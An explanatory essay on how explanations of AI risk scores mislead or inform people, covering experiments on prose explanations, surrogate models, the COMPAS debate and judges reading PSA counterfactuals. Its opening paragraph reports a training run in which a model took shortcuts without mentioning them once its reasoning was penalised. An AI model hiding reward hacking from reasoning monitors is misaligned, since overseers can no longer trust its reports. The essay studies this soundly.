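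Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

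These figures concern exam questions and shortcuts in training, so they don't measure how often a language model's reasons for a risk rating would omit the decisive fact. But they show that an explanation can look complete when it is not. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore distinguishes whether an explanation is faithful, whether people find it plausible, and whether it helps them do something.

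Written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how much each kind of explanation improved GPT-5-mini's predictions.

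| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Template naming the most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Reasons the model gave after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Predictions improved little with fluent rewriting or with reasons that the model gave after its answer, the kind Marusich and colleagues used. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of the benefit extended to predicting other models' answers. Reasoning from the Llama model improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. About three-quarters of the gain therefore seems to have come from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent reader's answer. Similarly,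 a well-argued paragraph about a defendant might help the judge guess the rating because it summarises his file well, even if the model relied on something else.

### Higher ratings, with no test behind them

People tend to feel that they understand more when a language model explains a chart to them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 128 people looked at seven charts about AI models, including SHAP charts, once with and once without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. They then rated a statement about understanding how the model in the chart worked and another about trusting its prediction.

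| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Chart only | Chart with text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | +0.35 |
| Trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.26 |

Only 75 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but their gains were similar to those of the full sample. Participants whose understanding ratings rose most also tended to have the largest increases in trust. The study did not test what participants had understood, and the paper acknowledges that the texts may have created an illusion of understanding. People who rarely used explanation tools gained more than frequent users, perhaps because they learned more or were easier to impress.

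Some of the texts also contained more than an interpretation of the chart. One chart highlighted a suspected defect on a circuit board. Because the prompt asked for any improvements in performance from such charts, the accompanying text added that they had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent in an earlier study. That gives readers a reason to trust the tool but doesn't help them understand how the model works. Felt understanding rose most for this chart, by 0.53 points. Participants spent only about 5 percent longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be due to chance, so they may have read the text instead of studying the chart.

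Some evidence suggests that prose can also improve demonstrated understanding. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by David Martens and others in which people understood a model's reasoning much better, by an objective measure, when they read stories based on SHAP scores than when they saw the scores. Some of the higher ratings in the experiment with 128 people may therefore be warranted. But the better understanding in Martens's study did not affect how often people agreed with the AI, so it is unclear whether it would improve decisions.

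### Two experiments on decisions

Marusich and colleagues tested 320 people's decisions directly. Half predicted incomes and half predicted whether students would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or propagandistic explanation. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

Explanations made no significant difference to people's accuracy or to how well their confidence matched it. They did affect how often people followed the AI, but only neutral explanations clearly made them follow it more. The evidence that persuasive explanations did so was weaker, and propagandistic ones had no reliable effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. When the researchers separated correct from incorrect predictions, explanations seemed to increase how often people followed incorrect predictions at least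 as much as correct ones. That would explain why following the AI more often did not make people more accurate. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirmation.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which explanations slightly improved decisions. The 240 participants, in Germany and Austria, judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. All had experience buying or evaluating used cars. They saw photographs, specifications and GPT-5.1's verdict, which was right for 75 percent of the cars. Half also read the model's explanations.

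Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.16 (95 percent confidence interval 1.00 to 1.33), raising accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The result was significant in the preregistered one-sided test but would have been borderline in a two-sided test.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

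The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gain in the first row raised overall accuracy by about 3.5 points, while the loss in the second lowered it by about 0.6. That loss was too small to distinguish from chance. Mishra and colleagues conclude that explanations made people follow the AI more without making them better at telling good advice from bad. No group averaged more than 67 percent correct, although always following the AI would have given them 75 percent.

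The two experiments may not conflict. Mishra and colleagues calculate that comparing two groups of 60 people would reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Marusich and colleagues had 80 people for each kind of explanation, so they could easily have missed an improvement of 3 points.

If the difference is real, the AI's accuracy may explain part of it. If an explanation makes people follow all advice 6 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 3 points with an AI that is right 75 percent of the time (4.5 gained minus 1.5 lost). It rises by about 2 points if the AI is right 68 percent of the time, roughly GPT-4o's accuracy on the students, and does not change if the AI is right half the time. If a well-written paragraph made judges rely more on a risk score, the effect on their accuracy would also depend on how often the score was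 right and how well they would have decided without it.

Feedback may matter too. Marusich's participants found out after every decision whether they had been right, so they could learn when to distrust the AI, and those who saw only predictions were already fairly good at this. Mishra's participants got no feedback, but they had relevant experience and could check a remark about a car's condition against its photographs. The experiments also used different language models and lengths of text, and neither tested which of these differences mattered.

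Mishra and colleagues also found that people treat agreement between an AI's verdicts as evidence when it is not. Some participants saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. When these agreed, seeing them made people follow correct advice more often (80.0 percent instead of 70.8) but overrule wrong advice less often (25.0 percent instead of 37.5). The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the two verdicts agreed.

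### Language models as stand-in readers

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen et al., May 2026) tested prose explanations on the language models that had written them, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rather than on people. The models were told to answer as someone with limited knowledge of machine learning. The paper reports that the explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy, and that irrelevant prose had much the same effect.

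These results are therefore only indirect evidence about a judge. When a language model outputs a confidence of 4 out of 5, the number need not correspond to anything like a feeling of understanding. A language model also processes the whole text, whereas a judge may skim it, tire of it or recall a similar defendant. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be more susceptible to fluent prose, but they did not test this on people. The experiments can show whether the prose contained information that a capable reader could use.

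The forecasts covered 60 weeks of one household's electricity use. In every test, the language models saw the inputs and the SHAP scores, and the researchers varied whether they also saw prose:

| Task | Correct without prose | Correct with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the placebo test | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Say how the forecast would change if the inputs changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
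| Judge a new forecast's error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise forecasts based on manipulated inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the first four differences is statistically significant, though three favour prose and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. Accuracy was 45.8 percent with the placebo, which was an explanation from a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 without prose, 3.95 with the real explanation and 3.90 with the placebo. The increase was significant for the real explanation but not quite for the placebo (p = .051), and confidence did not differ reliably between the two. The first test gives less support to the claim about confidence, because adding prose to the scores and error statistics did not raise confidence significantly.

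The prose explanations had their clearest effect when the inputs were manipulated. The researchers replaced the household's consumption in previous weeks with values far too low for winter or far too high for summer, then reran the forecast and the SHAP calculation. A language model explained the result, and readers judged whether the forecast was reliable. They accepted 85 percent of the manipulated forecasts with prose, compared with 70 percent without it. They also accepted slightly more of the genuine forecasts, 98.3 percent compared with 95.0, so the prose made them more accepting in general.

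The prose described the scores of the manipulated forecasts as if they made sense. Lukassen and colleagues had thought that a language model might point out that the inputs looked wrong, because it has learned about heating and seasons. They had asked it to explain why the model produced the forecast and how far to trust it, but had not asked it to look for errors in the data. A court clerk who typed 12 missed court dates instead of 2 could cause the same problem. The risk score would rise, SHAP would correctly attribute the increase to missed dates, and a language model with similar instructions might write a convincing explanation based on the wrong number.

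## Explanations that give the wrong reasons for a risk score

When the clerk typed 12 missed court dates instead of 2, SHAP still described the model correctly. Some other explanations match a model's scores for almost every defendant but are wrong about which features produced those scores.

### How a surrogate can agree for the wrong reason

One way to explain a complicated model is to build a simple one, called a surrogate, that imitates it. Software collects the complicated model's scores for many defendants and searches for a short rule that gives the same scores, and the court reads this rule as the explanation. Researchers usually judge a surrogate by how often it agrees with the original, which many papers call fidelity, but two models can give the same answers while using different features.

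Suppose a risk model rates everyone under 25 as high-risk and uses nothing else. In this invented town, young people also get arrested most often:

| Defendant | Age | Arrests in the past three years | Model: high if under 25 | Surrogate: high if three or more arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 4 | High | High |
| B | 21 | 3 | High | High |
| C | 22 | 5 | High | High |
| D | 24 | 3 | High | High |
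| E | 31 | 1 | Low | Low |
| F | 38 | 2 | Low | Low |
| G | 45 | 0 | Low | Low |
| H | 52 | 1 | Low | Low |

The surrogate gives the same rating as the model for all eight defendants, but it lists arrests as the reason, and the model does not use arrests. Checking more defendants like these would not reveal the mistake, but checking a 23-year-old with no arrests would, because the model rates her high and the surrogate rates her low. If two defendants in every hundred are like her, the surrogate still matches the model 98 percent of the time. The surrogate also gives wrong answers to "what if" questions. It predicts that defendant C would have a low score with one arrest instead of five, but the model would still rate him high because he is 22.

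Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that a surrogate can agree perfectly with a model and still mislead. In their proof, two features always have the same value, but the model uses the one people consider improper while the surrogate uses the one they consider legitimate. A second proof shows, roughly, that a surrogate can leave out the improper features and still agree closely with the model whenever the remaining features contain enough information to reconstruct them.

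Anyone who can run the model can catch this kind of error by changing one input at a time. The interventional version of SHAP does something similar, and it would give arrests an attribution of zero here. But an outsider who has only a list of past scores cannot run these checks, and researchers who studied the best-known risk assessment instrument were in that position.

### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

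COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending on a scale of 1 to 10. Its owner, Northpointe, now called equivant, does not publish the full formula. Angwin, Larson and colleagues obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. In May 2016, they reported in *Machine Bias*, for the news organisation ProPublica, that such software was biased against black people. The tool remains in use, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* examines its accuracy at a jail in New Mexico.

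ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a regression on 6,172 defendants that estimated how the chance of a medium or high score varied with race, sex, age group, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. When the other factors were equal, black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get such a score.

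The published coefficients show which defendants this figure describes. A white man aged 25 to 45 who faced a felony charge, had no earlier offences and did not reoffend had a 17.9 percent chance of a medium or high score. For a black man with the same characteristics, the chance was 25.9 percent, which is 45 percent higher. If both men had five earlier offences, the relative gap would be smaller, with chances of 45 percent for the white man and 57 percent for the black man.

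This regression is a surrogate for COMPAS. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that ProPublica treated the regression as an account of how COMPAS works. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in court records, so a surrogate can use race in their place, just as arrests replaced age in the table. Such a surrogate might produce the explanation that a person will probably be arrested "because they are black" even if the original model never uses race.

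### The objection about age

ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that these groups were too broad. In Broward County, the median black defendant was 27 and the median white defendant 33, so both belong to the middle group. If COMPAS gives higher scores to younger people within that group, black defendants in it will tend to score higher because of their age, and the regression will attribute the difference to race. (The critics had trouble describing the surrogate too. The preprint by Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) says that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age, although its own appendix lists the age groups.)

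To find out how COMPAS uses age, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest raw score at each age, before conversion to Northpointe's 1-to-10 scale. They reasoned that at most ages somebody has no criminal record and the least risky answers to every other question, so that person's score reflects age alone. The lowest scores formed a smooth curve, falling by 0.056 points per year up to about age 33, by 0.033 up to about 50, and by 0.021 after that. On this curve, a 27-year-old scores 0.34 points higher than a 33-year-old with the same record, but ProPublica's regression treats their ages as equal.

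Next, the team subtracted the age curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder, mainly from criminal history. Adding race to their most accurate method reduced its typical error from 0.521 points to 0.506. They therefore hypothesise that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" beyond its links with age and criminal history.

However, a difference that matters to defendants may change a model's error only slightly. If a model leaves out a feature that shifts one group's scores by d points, the average squared error grows by about d² × p(1 − p), where p is that group's share of the people. By this formula, a gap of 0.2 to 0.25 points between black and white defendants would explain the changes in error that Rudin and colleagues found with their four methods. On their curve, a young defendant's score changes by about that much over four years of age. The estimate is rough,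 because race overlaps with the other features and the data include more than two groups. Such a gap could also come from the questions about work, schooling and drug use, for which the team had no data.

Rudin's objection to ProPublica applies here too. A surrogate that uses race and one that does not reproduce COMPAS scores about equally well, so matching the scores does not show which is closer to the secret formula. Neither ProPublica's regression nor the critics' analysis therefore establishes whether COMPAS relies on race or a proxy for it. Rudin and colleagues also repeated ProPublica's regression on slightly different data and found a similar effect of race. They used the same age groups, so their result does not show how much of the effect would disappear if age were modeled more finely.

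Northpointe's guide gives a formula that multiplies age by a fixed weight, so a plot of the score against age would be a straight line. After Rudin and colleagues pointed out that this didn't match the curve they had found, the company replied that the formula was an informal description for practitioners. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin and colleagues take this reply as a sign that their curve is right. Northpointe also objected that Rudin and colleagues' tests "without age" still included age at first arrest, which is correlated with age.

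In 2016, before the argument about age groups, ProPublica defended the regression in its reply to Northpointe, saying that it was looking for a relationship between race and high scores among otherwise similar people. That is a more modest claim than one about the formula, but it still depends on whether a 27-year-old and a 33-year-old count as similar.

### Unequal errors without the use of race

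ProPublica's other main finding concerned mistakes, and it did not depend on a surrogate. For 7,214 defendants, the journalists compared each score with what happened over the next two years:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a medium or high score among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Share with a low score among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

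"Reoffended" here means that police arrested the person for a new crime, so the figures also reflect how police work. In the first two rows the mistakes hurt black defendants more, while in the third a medium or high score means much the same for both groups. These results are compatible because 51 percent of the black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants reoffended. A score that tracks rearrest will give more medium and high ratings to the group with more rearrests. COMPAS gave them to 59 percent of black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants. About four in ten of these ratings were wrong in either group, so a larger share of black defendants were wrongly rated medium or high.

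Criminologists who replied to ProPublica used the kind of comparison in the third row. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp point out in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that the accepted way to test for bias is to check whether a score predicts equally well for each group. They found rearrest rates of 29 percent for white and 35 percent for black defendants with low scores, 53 and 56 percent with medium scores, and 73 and 75 percent with high scores. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe also rejected the charge of racial bias.

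Rudin and colleagues show that a rule can make unequal errors across racial groups without using race. Their rule predicts an arrest only for people aged 24 or younger. Among people who were not arrested again, it wrongly flagged black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white defendants, because more of them were young. The gap for COMPAS was about 22 points. Unequal errors therefore do not prove that a score uses race.

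If the regression fails, the comparison of errors can still hold, although the preprint also argues that it would fail too. A man who would not have reoffended may wait in jail because of a high score, whether his race or his age made it high. A better explanation of the formula would not settle whether it is fair for a court to accept a tool that makes such errors.

### Law students and a bail model they would reject

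ProPublica's readers saw an explanation that made a risk score look unacceptable. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether an explanation could also make an unacceptable model look fine. They asked 47 law students with at least some familiarity with bail decisions which of 37 features a bail model should and should not use. The students most often rejected race and gender. They most wanted the model to consider earlier time in jail and earlier missed court dates, and missed court dates also appear on the judge's screen.

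The researchers then used the records of about 32,000 defendants to build a model that relied on race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. They also produced three surrogates that agreed closely with the model, and chose which features each could mention. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

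| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage is based on only about ten people, but a rise from roughly 10 percent to 70 or 88 is too large to be due to chance. Participants were misled even though they had read a warning that the explanations were correlational and not causal. The warning may have failed because it did not mention that the model might be using features that the surrogate left out.

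Most of the increase in trust came from leaving out race and gender. Adding the two features students wanted raised trust from 70 to 88 percent. That is a difference of about two people, which could easily be chance. As in the job centres, wrong or strange reasons seem to have mattered more to people than familiar ones.

The students were sensible to reject bail models that use race, and they applied this standard correctly, but to false information. The experiment measured their trust in the model, not how well they thought they understood it. Still, someone who had seen the most trusted surrogate would have had what seemed to be good grounds for believing that the model relied on criminal history.

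Of six other students who could question the software, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it. Other researchers have found ways to make several widely used explanation methods produce misleading explanations, so the problem is not limited to surrogates of this kind. A developer could also produce the same misleading result without bad intentions, by keeping race out of a surrogate because it seems improper to mention it.

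### The case for models people can read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concludes that courts should use interpretable models, which are simple enough in form for people to follow, instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because nobody would need the original model if the surrogate matched it completely. This is a strong argument against using surrogates in court, because a judge cannot know whether the surrogate is wrong about the defendant in front of her. It does not rule out every explanation, since a true statement about part of a model is incomplete without being wrong, as Fleisher's defence of idealisation suggests.

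The rejoinder contains an example of a readable model, which Rudin and colleagues do not recommend using. It predicts an arrest if any of these conditions holds:

- The defendant is a man aged 19 or 20.
- The defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three earlier offences.
- The defendant has more than three earlier offences.

A judge can work out the model's prediction in her head and answer any "what if" question about it. She can also see the model's flaws. It uses sex, which the law students rejected, and it predicts that a man with a clean record will offend if he is 19 or 20, but not if he is 18 or 21.

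Readable models also make it easier for a judge to account for facts the model doesn't use. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a points table, the judge could see how much the two missed court dates added to the score and decide how much to subtract because of the letter from the hospital.

Data errors are another reason. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after someone made a mistake on his COMPAS form. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not overturn the decision because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. A surrogate that was right about most prisoners would not have settled whether it had, because the surrogate could still have been wrong about him.

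The COMPAS questionnaire has over 130 items, so Rudin estimates that more than half of all completed questionnaires contain an error if 1 percent of entries are wrong. But equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most items concern a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. The rejoinder accepts that the violence score uses at most 26 items, so about 23 percent of those scores would involve an error at the same 1 percent rate.

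Part of this argument is against secrecy rather than complexity. Northpointe has described COMPAS as a logistic regression, a standard and fairly simple kind of model, so publishing the formula might be enough to make the model understandable. Rudin calls both secret and overly complicated models black boxes, but only the complicated ones would need replacing.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

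Rudin calls it a myth that simple models necessarily predict less well than complex ones, particularly for data organised into meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) tested the claim on records from Broward County and Kentucky, predicting six types of crime over six months and two years. The black-box models were not significantly better than the interpretable ones in any of the 12 tasks.

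The interpretable models also generally predicted better than COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, a published points table that many US courts use. A likely reason is that Wang and colleagues fitted their models to local records. They found that models from one place tended to work less well in the other. Readability cannot explain the advantage, since the Public Safety Assessment is readable too.

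Results in the 2018 preprint are slightly less favourable to simple models. When predicting any new offence in Broward County, logistic regression was wrong in 33.0 percent of cases, and three more complex methods were wrong in 29.8 to 32.1 percent. The best of the three would make about 32 fewer mistakes per 1,000 defendants than logistic regression. But when the researchers gave that method one more feature, race, its error rose to 31.3 percent, so some of its advantage may have been due to chance. For violent offences, the four methods' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

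Predictions of reoffending have limited accuracy whatever the method. Criminal Legal News describes a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which untrained people who knew seven facts about a defendant predicted reoffending with 67 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Perhaps a complex model has little advantage because the files contain little else that helps predict reoffending. That explanation would not apply to photographs or long documents, and none of these comparisons included a language model that reads the whole case file.

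### Whether a readable model prevents causal misreading

If the judge's score came from a readable model, "because of two missed court dates" could correctly describe how the model reached the score, but she would still not know why the defendant missed them. A readable model may even make it more tempting to read the explanation as causal, because a judge who has confirmed the arithmetic has one less reason to be careful.

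No study described here has tested whether judges misread readable models in this way. But lay participants in Xuan and colleagues' study and data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study drew unsupported conclusions even from models they could inspect directly.

A readable model can't show whether its data are fair. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the COMPAS reconstruction, Alexandra Chouldechova argues that bias from unrepresentative data may be just as hard to detect in a simple model. Rudin and colleagues answer that detecting it would often be much easier, and they doubt that ProPublica would have investigated COMPAS if everyone had known it was a simple function of age and criminal history. They may be right about ProPublica, but a published rule that counts arrests does not reveal whether police arrest some groups more readily for the same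 conduct.

The features a readable model uses can also be partly arbitrary. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. In the invented town, "under 25" and "three or more arrests" would predict reoffending equally well for the eight defendants, so a developer could publish whichever rule sounded better. Unlike a surrogate, though, the published rule would determine the scores. If the court adopted the rule about arrests, the 23-year-old with no arrests would get a low score.

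## How judges use risk scores and explanations in bail and sentencing

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a published points table for decisions about release before trial, and it is simple enough to work out on paper. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the foundation Arnold Ventures paid for its development and that dozens of US jurisdictions now give it to judges. The PSA is a readable model in Rudin's sense, so when a judge misunderstands it, the cause can't be secrecy or complexity.

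### From nine facts to a recommendation

The PSA estimates three risks: that a released defendant will miss a court date, that police will arrest him again, and that they will arrest him for a violent offence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors, each of which counts toward at least one of the estimates:

| Factor | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
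|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | No | Yes | Only with a violent charge |
| Current charge is violent | No | No | Yes |
| Another charge already pending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier felony conviction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier violent conviction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Missed court in the past two years | Yes | Yes | No |
| Missed court longer ago | Yes | No | No |
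| Earlier sentence to incarceration | No | Yes | No |

Each factor adds points. In the new-arrest score, a pending charge adds 3 points and an earlier sentence to incarceration adds 2, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). One missed court date in the past two years adds 1 point, and two or more add 2. The software converts the point totals for missing court and for a new arrest into scores from 1 to 6, with 6 the highest risk. It reports the estimate for violence only as a flag, which appears when the points for violence reach 4.

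These rules give some details that the line on the judge's screen left out. In the new-arrest score, a second recent missed court date adds one more point, any beyond the second add nothing, and one from ten years ago doesn't count. The score would stay the same if a clerk typed 12 recent missed dates instead of 2.

Each jurisdiction turns the two scores into a recommendation using its own matrix, a grid that assigns a level of supervision to each combination of scores. The lowest level is usually release on the defendant's own recognisance, meaning a promise to return to court, and higher levels add conditions such as regular check-ins or electronic monitoring. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* places a defendant who scores 1 on both scales at risk level 1 and anyone who scores 6 for missing court at level 5, and it raises the level by one for the violence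 flag. Two defendants with identical records can get different recommendations in different counties because local officials chose different matrices. The explanation "because of two missed court dates" therefore gives only part of the reason for a recommendation, which also depends on local policy about what to do with people who have that score.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to show the person's result on all nine factors next to the scores, so a judge who gets the PSA always gets a modest explanation with it. None of the court trials described below separated the effect of the scores from the effect of the factor results.

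### What a cause means at bail and at sentencing

At a bail hearing, the defendant is still presumed innocent, and the judge decides whether to release him and on what conditions. By law, her decision depends mainly on what he is likely to do. At sentencing, he has been convicted and the judge decides his punishment. His likely conduct can still matter, but so do how much he is to blame and whether the sentence will deter others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, that this makes sentences hard to interpret. A judge who imprisons a low-risk offender may have misjudged his risk, or she may think he deserves prison.

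The same fact can count against a defendant at a bail hearing and in his favor at sentencing. Being 22 raises a defendant's new-arrest score, but a sentencing judge may regard a young man as less responsible for what he did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of a sentencing risk tool in Virginia, in which age was one of the traits associated with sentences more lenient than the tool recommended. A judge who reads "high risk because he is 22" as a statement about the man's character is treating a prediction as a reason to blame him.

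Bail also raises a causal question that a risk score doesn't address, namely whether bail would change anything. Imai and colleagues note that a risk score estimates what will happen if the judge does not intervene. For rearrest, they sort defendants by what would happen under each decision:

| | No rearrest with cash bail | Rearrest with cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **No rearrest without bail** | Bail is unnecessary | Bail backfires |
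| **Rearrest without bail** | Bail prevents the arrest | Bail makes no difference |

A risk score can at best separate high-risk defendants from low-risk ones, but a judge also needs to know which release conditions would reduce the risk. She might not learn this even from a complete explanation of why a defendant is high-risk. For example, a text reminder may help a man who keeps forgetting his hearings more than a financial penalty would. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* cites research in which reminders improved court appearance by roughly 30 to 50 percent, and adds that no methodologically adequate study shows the same for requiring defendants to pay money before release.

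### Eight judges read counterfactual explanations

Few researchers have shown explanations to working judges. For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues asked eight sitting state judges to think aloud while deciding whether to release fictional defendants. The judges averaged 16 years on the bench, and all worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The researchers based the cases on the records of real defendants in an Iowa county, but made up the names, dates of birth and races.

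Each judge first saw a defendant's charge, the nine factors, the scores, and a recommendation from A (least restrictive) to F. After deciding, she saw a counterfactual explanation and could revise her decision. The researchers produced it by trying every possible change to a single factor and keeping those that would have altered the recommendation. Changes that would have made the recommendation milder appeared in one box and those that would have made it stricter in another. Since the researchers could check every combination of inputs, the explanations matched the model's behavior exactly.

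The judges read a short tutorial and answered questions about how to read the boxes before starting, but they still almost always mistook the hypothetical changes for new facts. One judge, looking at a box in which a defendant had missed one court date instead of two, said "he's only got one failure to appear." Others wanted to know more about a pending charge that existed only in the explanation. When a screen showed both boxes, the judges could not see how both could be true, and one asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" Yacoby and colleagues warn that detaining a defendant because of a conviction he didn't have would probably violate his right to due process.

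Once the interviewers made clear that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges went back to their original decisions. The paper's title quotes one of the judges.

The first four judges had received no advice on how to use the explanations, because the researchers did not want to influence them. The researchers gave the other four a live presentation with examples. In one, a judge learns that a recommendation depended on whether the defendant was 22 or 23, and can adjust it if she thinks a year's difference in age is unimportant. These four judges could correctly describe what a counterfactual explanation was, but when they worked on a case a few minutes later, they made the same mistake as the first group. Once corrected, they too ignored the explanations. A study that tests readers' understanding only during training may miss this kind of failure.

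One judge did see a use for the explanations. The judge said that if a single change moved the recommendation several steps, it would raise doubts about "the underlying math". The judge could also imagine a hearing at which lawyers showed that an old missed court date no longer reflected the defendant's life. It would then help to know how much the recommendation depended on that date. The defendant with the hospital letter is such a case, because a judge who doesn't hold his missed court dates against him can look up what the PSA would have recommended without them.

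More worryingly, another judge kept the original decision after learning that the changes were hypothetical, and added, "I'd just even be more firmly convinced I was right." Nothing in the explanation supported the decision, so this sounds like unwarranted confidence, though it is a single remark. The researchers report no ratings of confidence or understanding, but the explanations seem to have given the judges as a group little understanding of the PSA and little additional confidence.

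### What the judges made of the PSA itself

The interviews also show that publishing the PSA's points table does not guarantee that judges understand the scores. One judge with regular experience of the PSA objected that a young defendant with no criminal record had a new-arrest score of 2, although "he's only got the one charge." The judge seems to have read the score as a summary of present or past charges, but it estimates the chance of a future arrest, which is higher for younger people.

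Most of the judges said the nine factors and the charge mattered more to them than the scores. Some of them still deferred to the recommendation. One followed it when the risk was very low or very high and studied the individual factors otherwise. Another followed it for consistency unless it differed greatly from the judge's own view. A third believed that judges in the district had been "asked to defer to the PSA". In fact, judges were told in training that the decision was theirs, but also that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it.

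A judge who claimed never to look at the recommendations called the PSA "totally not valid for domestic violence cases". This overstates a real limitation. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's guide acknowledges that the scores of people charged with domestic violence predict only new offences or violent offences in general, not domestic violence in particular. Someone who knows what a model leaves out understands part of what she needs to know to tell when it is wrong, even if she cannot explain how it calculates its scores.

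We should treat these statements with some caution, because judges do not always describe accurately how they decide. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment on bail decisions, a rule with only two factors best fit the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. Yacoby and colleagues point out that judges may also have a professional reason to play down a scoring tool's influence.

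### Why the judges set the explanations aside

Yacoby and colleagues think that the judges misunderstood the explanations because of their legal training. Law students learn to ask whether a plaintiff would still have suffered harm if the defendant had acted more carefully, or whether a manager would have dismissed an employee of a different race. These questions are about what someone did in the case at hand. A counterfactual explanation of the PSA instead changes the defendant's age or record to show how the model works. Judges are not used to asking that kind of question, so they took the altered record as evidence about the defendant. When they learned that it was not, they saw no reason to consider it.

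This account is plausible, but the study could not test it, because nobody without legal training did the same task. The procedure may have caused part of the confusion. A person who makes a decision, receives more information and is then asked whether they want to change the decision will naturally assume that the information is about the case. The credit card applicants whom Xuan and colleagues interviewed made a different mistake with counterfactuals, treating the listed features as the most important ones, but they were answering questions about a score and had no decision to make. The judges were also used to the PSA without such explanations, and more thorough training might have helped them.

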